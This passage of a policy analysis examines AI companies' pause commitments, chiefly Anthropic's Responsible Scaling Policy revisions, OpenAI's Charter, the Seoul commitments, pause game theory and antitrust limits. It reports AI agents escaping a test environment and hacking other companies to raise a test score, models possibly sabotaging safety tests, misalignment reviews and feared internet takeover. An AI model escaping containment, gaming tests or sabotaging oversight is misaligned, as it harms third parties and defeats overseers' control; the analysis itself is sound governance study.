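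Version 2 justified this clause by saying that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This reasoning is an example of the replacement problem. But the clause would have applied in a close race, when a company most wants to be released from its promise, and Anthropic itself would have judged whether a rival's safeguards were good enough. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it replaced the policy without ever having needed the clause.

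### New safeguards in May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, still described the RSP as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing ..." without adequate safeguards. It changed only a footnote about who might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The ASL-3 security standard had already excluded from its scope the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

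Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for helping with weapons, though it had not established that it had. The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and tighter control over access to the model's weights.

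The policy worked as its drafters had hoped in one respect. Anthropic did not wait for proof of danger, and it credits the RSP with pushing it to develop better classifiers. The footnote is more troubling. Anthropic reasonably argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. But because Anthropic narrowed the security standard a week before it had to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have delayed the model to meet the original one.

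May 2025 was also an easy test, because Anthropic could add the safeguards at what it called reasonable cost and still release the model. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company later disclosed a gap in the safeguards' classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and revised its earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result.

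### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Under the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing or misusing its models, that no malicious insider, including the chief executive, could do so either, and that the models themselves have no dangerous goals. Anthropic's own list includes ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development that AI systems search for threats, and regular studies of how Claude behaves. A company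 could do everything on Anthropic's list and still be unable to make the arguments on the industry list. Under the older policies, missing safeguards were a reason to stop.

Version 3.0 also added two kinds of publication. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals that Anthropic describes as public but not binding. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had been moderately confident of meeting the goal and judged the result itself, but outsiders can at least check progress against a dated goal.

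In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must explain how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve it. This is a useful check on the replacement argument, because the people who want to release a model can no longer accept that argument on their own.

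In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. Anthropic, like every other company, already had that freedom, so the statement reassures readers about Anthropic's intentions without committing the company to anything.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version, has been in force since 8 July. Appendix A contains what remains of the pause commitment. The policy's promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

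Anthropic can reach that threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company might "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. In the second case, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

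Doubling the rate is harder than it sounds, because it means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). Researchers who became twice as productive might achieve far less.

Once a model is highly capable, or is about to be, Anthropic has to look at its competitors:

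1. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it must match or exceed their protection. It will delay until it can.
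3. If neither is true, Appendix A does not require a delay.

Anthropic also promises, for all models, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two rivals are three months behind. If both have excellent safeguards, Anthropic must match them before it continues. If one is careless, the second promise no longer applies, and the first never did because the rivals are too close. Anthropic may then continue, even if its own safeguards are worse than the careful rival's. The same is true if Anthropic can't find out how good the rivals' safeguards are, and companies keep much of this information secret.

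The appendix reverses the burden of proof. Version 2 required Anthropic to stop unless it could point to a reckless rival, whereas the appendix lets it continue unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind.

### Anthropic's argument for the change

Anthropic bases its case on the claim that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, which is truer of some dangers than of others. If Claude refuses to help a terrorist and another company's model agrees, the refusal has prevented little. But if Anthropic trained a model that sabotaged its own safety tests, the harm would add to whatever happened at other laboratories, and a rival's failure would not make Anthropic's any less likely. In the model at the start of this report, p is high for misuse by the public and may be much lower for accidents inside the company, yet version 3.0 makes the promise depend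 on competitors in both cases.

The next step in the argument is that a lone pause would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, while careful ones lost their ability to do safety research. This is most convincing for a long pause. A company that stopped training for three months would keep its existing models, customers and researchers, and could spend the time on the missing safeguards. The claim also assumes that the leading developer's work doesn't help its rivals. Anthropic seems to doubt this, since it later told an outside evaluator to remove material from a published assessment because the material "could accelerate other AI developers". If the leader's discoveries leak or rivals copy its products, continuing to train speeds up those rivals too.

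Defenders of the change also argue that a strict trigger tempts companies to decide they have not reached it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older policy's first threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like". It described a similar temptation to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance would be easy.

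This is the strongest part of the case, because the temptation is real and grows with how much the company would lose by stopping. Anthropic's behavior in May 2025 doesn't refute it, since the company gave up relatively little by accepting the trigger then. But the argument is about who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's temptation would matter less if an independent body could make that decision. Anthropic recommends such outside judges for the whole industry, but it weakened the consequence for itself before any existed.

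Anthropic also gave two practical reasons. The federal government had turned against regulation, so Anthropic could not count on it to regulate rivals, and the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. On the second point, it cited a RAND report that called the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise that level of security, but a weaker reason to drop the pause, which was meant for cases in which a model needed safeguards that Anthropic could not provide.

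### The objections

Many people had understood the old policy as binding, and some at Anthropic had encouraged them to. In his October 2023 essay "RSPs are pauses done right", Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger presented such policies as a better route to a pause than an open-ended moratorium. Staff who joined the company and outsiders who supported it may have relied on the promise to pause. By 2026 Anthropic had already received much of the benefit of making that promise, as in Kydland and Prescott's patent example.

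Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people and conceded that the RSP had easily given the impression of being a hard commitment. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

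The first point is correct, and it was always the RSP's weakness as a credible commitment. The board could amend the policy, and nobody outside the company could sue. The second point fits version 2 much better than version 1, whose exception required an imminent catastrophe. Someone relying on the 2023 text had little reason to expect ordinary competition to end the promise.

A pause would also have been a powerful public signal. Anthropic had originally hoped to use its thresholds to warn other companies and governments that a danger had arrived and ask them to act. It now says that test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone. A company that gave up revenue because it feared its own model would be harder to dismiss than one that published another report. But pausing would be risky, because rivals might take its customers.

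Anthropic now has far more to lose from a pause than it did in 2023, when it promised to keep its finances ready for one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion in hand. By his reading of the filing, AI that improves AI is central to Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

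Critics also object that Anthropic evaluates itself. The policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The Trust may request a review at other times, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but this is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

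### METR reviews the risk reports

The most important outside check has come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). Anthropic published its second report in August.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the report's claim that misaligned models, meaning models with harmful goals of their own, posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out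 misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement is less reassuring because an argument based on limited ability will stop holding as the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed their review, but it allowed publication without redactions. Allowing such criticism to appear counts in its favor, although reviewers who need their subject's permission to publish are not fully independent.

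METR had much better access for its next study. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that a small team spent 11 weeks looking at internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on which benchmarks the team used and how it used them, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

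METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers know how much is missing, but they cannot check METR's judgment and have to trust it.

The company's public and private accounts also differed. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one set of figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with that figure but gave readers much less warning of how close the company was to doubling its speed.

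METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Even a measured doubling would not settle the question, because under the policy the answer also depends on the cause and on what is likely to happen next. Anthropic had rewritten its definition of this threshold twice since February. The July version made the threshold harder to meet by excluding the case in which AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere.

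### The threshold is met

Anthropic announced the result in its S-1, the document an American company files before a stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", and not on what it had observed from current models.

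A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Relying on forecasts makes sense for a safety policy, since benchmark results reflect research that has already taken place. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR listed such forecasts among the material it could not share.

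Once the threshold was met, version 3.4 called for the measures on Anthropic's own list: security research, comprehensive records, studies of Claude's behavior, jailbreak testing, and Risk Reports with outside review. Much of this was already under way. Only Appendix A provided for a delay, and only if Anthropic had clear evidence of a long lead or strong evidence that all its close competitors were safe. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

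Version 2.2 would have been stricter. It had a separate threshold for AI that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it required safeguards beyond ASL-3 for models that crossed it. If a model had crossed it before those safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had to either stop, or invoke its escape clause and explain to the US government why regulation was urgent. The comparison is inexact because the older threshold concerned what a model could do, while the November finding concerned expected progress. Still, Anthropic had originally promised to pause in this kind of situation.

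The announcement partly supports the claim that strict triggers discourage honesty. Anthropic declared its most serious threshold met, based on a forecast, when doing so did not require it to stop training. It might have been slower to reach that conclusion if it had been required to stop. But Anthropic was probably candid partly because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

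In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's leader proposed principles for legislation that would bind every frontier developer. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as the latest.

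## Promises to stop that depend on other AI developers

Anthropic's current policy requires it to delay a highly capable model only if it has a long lead or its close competitors are demonstrably safe. Other developers' promises also depend on their rivals. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a rival that was careful about safety. Later policies let a company relax its own safeguards if a rival is careless.

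### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit laboratory with no products. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It warns that the last stage of building AGI could become a race that leaves no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

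OpenAI promised to step aside if another careful laboratory was about to finish the work, because two careful laboratories racing each other might both cut corners. The prospect of someone else doing the work is usually an argument against withdrawing, but this promise was meant to let the other laboratory finish it.

The trigger requires three judgments: whether the other project is careful enough, how likely it is to succeed within two years, and whether it is ahead of OpenAI. The Charter doesn't specify who makes them, so in practice OpenAI does. If OpenAI gave a rival a 60% chance of success within two years and itself 65%, it could say the rival was not ahead. A company that raises money by telling investors it will lead has a strong incentive to believe this. The words "typical" and "case-by-case" also allow OpenAI to refuse even if the rival's odds are high enough.

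OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the condition. It came closest to joining one in November 2023, when the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and approached Anthropic about a merger. Amodei declined, and nothing public shows that the board was invoking the Charter. An essay summarized in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* argues that Anthropic is the kind of project the Charter describes and that OpenAI should now stop competing with it. But a safety-focused culture meets only part of the condition, and OpenAI could easily argue that Anthropic failed to meet even this part when it dropped its own pause commitment.

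It is unclear whether the promise is still in force. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites it, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to keep the company's incentives sound. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles that do not include the promise. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concludes that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

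That is a slight overstatement, because the new principles neither mention the Charter nor repeal it, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But OpenAI has stopped presenting the promise as one of its guiding principles. Altman pledged in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but did not explain the omission. OpenAI instead says it expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", though it does not specify what would trigger one or promise to stop.

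### Safeguards that a careless rival can loosen

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for models that could cause severe harm. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
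- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves decisions about safeguards to the company's leadership, overseen by a board committee. Critics quickly singled out the new provision, Fortune (2025) reported. The fourth condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the worst developer's level, but allows them to fall almost that far. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet the condition.

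The third condition should therefore matter most. It is much easier to meet for misuse by the public than for accidents inside the company, because a rival's conduct barely affects those accidents. Requiring the company to announce any change also lets outsiders check it, which they could not do with a private exception.

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tests models for "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The February 2025 version argued that some protections are worth much less to society unless every relevant developer adopts them. It said Google's own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

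The argument is reasonable for the security of model weights, since a thief who can't steal Google's model may steal an equally capable one elsewhere. But Google's sentence applies to the framework's protocols in general. It also lacks OpenAI's four conditions, so Google could rely on it without showing that a rival had done anything dangerous or announcing that its own safeguards had changed.

### The Seoul commitments

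The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a widely signed promise to stop, have no exception for what rivals do. The British and South Korean governments arranged the commitments, and 16 companies agreed to them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signers included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more, including the chipmaker Nvidia, joined later.

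Each company promised that before a summit in Paris in February 2025 it would publish thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable. It also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

The companies choose their own thresholds, though, and may revise them. A developer that wants to follow a careless rival can redefine what counts as intolerable instead of relying on an exception. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul promise, because it lets the company continue in some cases without a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic could reply that its risk reports have to justify each decision, and that the Seoul commitments don't say how a company must measure risk.

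By December 2025, METR had counted 12 developers with published frameworks, all among the 20 signers. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, missed its own May deadline for finishing it, and published the final version in August. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

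Those grades measure what companies wrote, and it is harder to tell whether the companies followed it. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and not publishing details of its safety tests until weeks later. Google said it was honoring the commitments. No court or regulator had the job of deciding who was right. The dispute was also about transparency, and a promise to be transparent is much easier to keep than a promise to abandon a model.

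### Why labs that want to pause may still race

By the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies were saying that no company could slow down alone. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI temporarily paused training.

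"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees, followed a week later. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reproduced the letter's text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It describes each company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

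Axios reported that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and endorsed it as a company. The endorsement committed OpenAI to little, since the company said only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing even if it knows the other will pause. Many of the letter's signers seem to hold a more hopeful view, that the labs face what game theorists call an assurance problem. Both labs would rather pause together than race, but each will race if it doubts the other will pause. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate this, with lab A's listed first in each pair.

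| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If developer A is certain that developer B will pause, A does better by pausing (a payoff of 4) than by racing (3). If A is certain that B will race, it does better by racing (2) than by pausing (0). Once both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone, although both would prefer that they both pause.

A is usually not certain what B will do. Let q be the probability A assigns to B pausing. On average, A gets 4q by pausing and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, by racing, so it should pause only if q is more than two-thirds.

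More rivals make a joint pause harder. Suppose a lab has four rivals, believes that each will independently pause with 90% probability, and expects a single racer to spoil the pause for everyone. The chance that all four pause is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is slightly too low to justify pausing, so the lab may race even though it trusts each rival a great deal.

Verification changes the calculation in two ways. Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a lab that secretly races, early enough for the other lab to resume, so that both get 2. An honest lab then loses less by trusting a cheat, and a cheat gains less. A should now pause if

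q > 2(1 − d) / (3 − d).

If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the labs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and the condition would become q > 2(1 − d) / (1 + d).

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Confidence needed if racing alone is worth 3 | Confidence needed if it is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | more than 67% | no confidence is enough |
| 0.5 | more than 40% | more than 67% |
| 0.8 | more than 18% | more than 22% |
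| 1 | anything above zero | anything above zero |

Good inspection can thus preserve a pause even when the leaders of both labs would cheat if they could get away with it. But it has to catch cheating quickly, and the honest lab has to be able to restart. An annual audit would be of little use if a few months of secret training gave the cheating lab a decisive lead.

The biologists who halted gene-splicing experiments in 1974 could rely on published results to reveal if someone broke the moratorium, but an AI developer can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it.

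### Amodei's September plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He argued that a general slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

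Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Second, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for rivals. Amodei called that step the key to verifying any promise about pace.

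Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Axios later listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter too. That month, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the leading labs to work together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They thought a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

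Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank, whereas these evaluators would have no such power behind them. A pause among labs may not need punishment, because a lab that cheats loses its advantage if the others resume work. But the others must first learn of the cheating, and they can't get much assurance from METR's reviews while Anthropic can redact them.

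Even a well-informed evaluator needs a definite rule to check. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) supports the general idea of choosing how fast AI develops, and prefers it to stopping and resuming later from a worse position. But he complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. A promise to "pace" can't solve the assurance problem while each lab can say its current speed is right.

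The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security did little to fill this gap. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so the signers could not count on some of their most important rivals to keep even these promises.

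### A waiting period

Amodei made a more definite proposal on 30 November. After training a much stronger model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait would interrupt the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor, but the developer could still sell the new model and train others.

Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. If a new generation of models took 120 days to build and the full wait were added to that time, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, compared with 50 to 75% for the longer wait. The real slowdown would be smaller, since researchers could keep using the previous model. Anthropic also decides which of its models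 advance the frontier enough for the wait to apply. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait.

Anthropic had also postponed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. The Straits Times reported that the delay had let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

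Anthropic's CEO wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If so, Anthropic gave up a substantial part of its lead without any promise from its rivals. OpenAI also paused training on its own after the July incident. It did so again in September after another escape, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

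These pauses weaken the claim that no lab can slow down alone. A lab evidently can for some weeks, at least when it has an urgent problem to fix or wants to show that it is careful. They are weaker evidence that a lab could pause for a year, which would give a rival time to overtake it. Amodei still considers a general halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

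### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. The worry is reasonable because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for audits and evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and a limit on the rate of progress could protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. Anthropic was winning the race in September, according to Karpf.

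O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that the signers he knew were sincere. He suspected that critics preferred to look for hidden motives because it is disturbing to think that people really believe the danger is this serious. His reply may answer an accusation of bad faith, but a sincere proposal can still help the company that makes it.

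The details of Amodei's plan are better evidence. An industry seeking protection would typically want one mild federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable even if they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both positions, though he considers Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate". A rule that applied only to the few most advanced developers would also spare most new competitors. The charge of seeking protection is stronger against a private agreement among the leading developers, where no legislature would set the terms.

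### Would a joint pause be legal?

American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile when competitors agree to limit what they produce. A joint pause would have a similar effect because it would delay better products that customers want. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause Anthropic had proposed.

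Good motives do not necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, which it said would prevent cheap and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety. AI developers could argue that their agreement is different because it is narrow and addresses specific dangers, but they would still be asking a court to accept a similar argument.

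Legal uncertainty can deter companies from cooperating even if they would eventually win in court. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers contact counterparts at other labs about security problems. The lawyers would presumably be even more cautious about a pause, because jointly delaying a product is far harder to defend than sharing a warning about a security flaw.

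In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and thereby reduced the value of the consumers' subscriptions. The complaint relies on the executives' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public support for the same idea is not by itself an agreement, but a company's promise to slow down if its rivals do looks very much like an offer. Making such a promise clearer helps rivals decide whether to slow down, but it also helps plaintiffs argue that the companies had an agreement.

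The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as a way to protect their market position, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. A broad exemption could let companies coordinate on prices or products in the name of safety.

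A narrower solution is for regulators to explain what the law already permits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented its contributors with the view that existing principles can already distinguish genuine, narrowly designed safety cooperation from a cartel. In February 2026, the two federal antitrust agencies asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University that favors free markets, responded that such collaboration can promote competition, especially in AI. Guidance would help with shared tests and warnings about security flaws, but it would probably help less with a joint pause, because the purpose of a pause is to delay products.

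Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by acting separately or by asking the government to impose the same rule on everyone. Antitrust law generally protects lobbying, and Fortune reported that even the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), compared several ways to make developers stop together when one of their models fails a test for dangerous abilities. The options included public pressure, a voluntary agreement, a shared auditor and a legal requirement. A legal requirement would give each lab a reason to expect the others to stop, without any lab having to promise a competitor that it will.

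## Rules and structures that make withdrawal credible

A lab has reason to keep a promise to withdraw when R + (1 − p)D > L, where R is the damage the lab would suffer if it were seen to break the promise, p is the chance that someone else does the work after it withdraws, D is the harm the project would do, and L is the income the lab would lose by withdrawing. A law that made every AI developer stop would lower p, but such laws are rare. Attempts to make the promise credible therefore usually raise R, reduce L, or give the decision to people who would personally lose little by withdrawing and may therefore give more weight to D.

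### Contract terms

Suppliers often restrict what a government may do with their products. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), an agency that buys ordinary commercial software normally starts from the supplier's standard terms, including its rules on acceptable use. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were instead "other transactions". In this kind of agreement, the two sides negotiate nearly everything, including how they will settle disputes, so a lab gets only the protections it bargains for.

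A contract term that prohibits a use gives the lab a legal claim it would otherwise lack. OpenAI could not normally sue the government for violating other people's privacy rights, but if its contract repeats those rights, a violation is also a breach of contract. However, the government interprets the contract first. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that a federal contractor typically has to keep working during a dispute and can usually win only money, months or years later. An "other transaction" agreement need not provide even this remedy.

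Loose wording further weakens the claim. OpenAI's contract allows lawful uses consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that the first phrase covers whatever operations the department requires, and that the military could probably write the protocols itself.

A right to terminate lowers L, because the lab can leave without paying damages. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company could end the contract if the department violated its terms. But the lab has to find out about the violation first, and leaving does not undo it. A government at war may also refuse to stop using the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended heavily on Claude, and that if Anthropic told them to stop, the administration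 would use its powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

An audit right makes it more likely that someone discovers a breach. In the earlier example, a one-in-four chance of discovery reduced an R of $200 million to an expected $50 million. An auditor who raised the chance to three in four would raise the expected cost to $150 million. A lab could also use audits to learn what its customer was doing, which Microsoft had to learn from newspapers. OpenAI's published terms don't provide for an outside auditor, and Tillipman (2026) argues that the government often fails to secure audit rights for itself when it buys AI.

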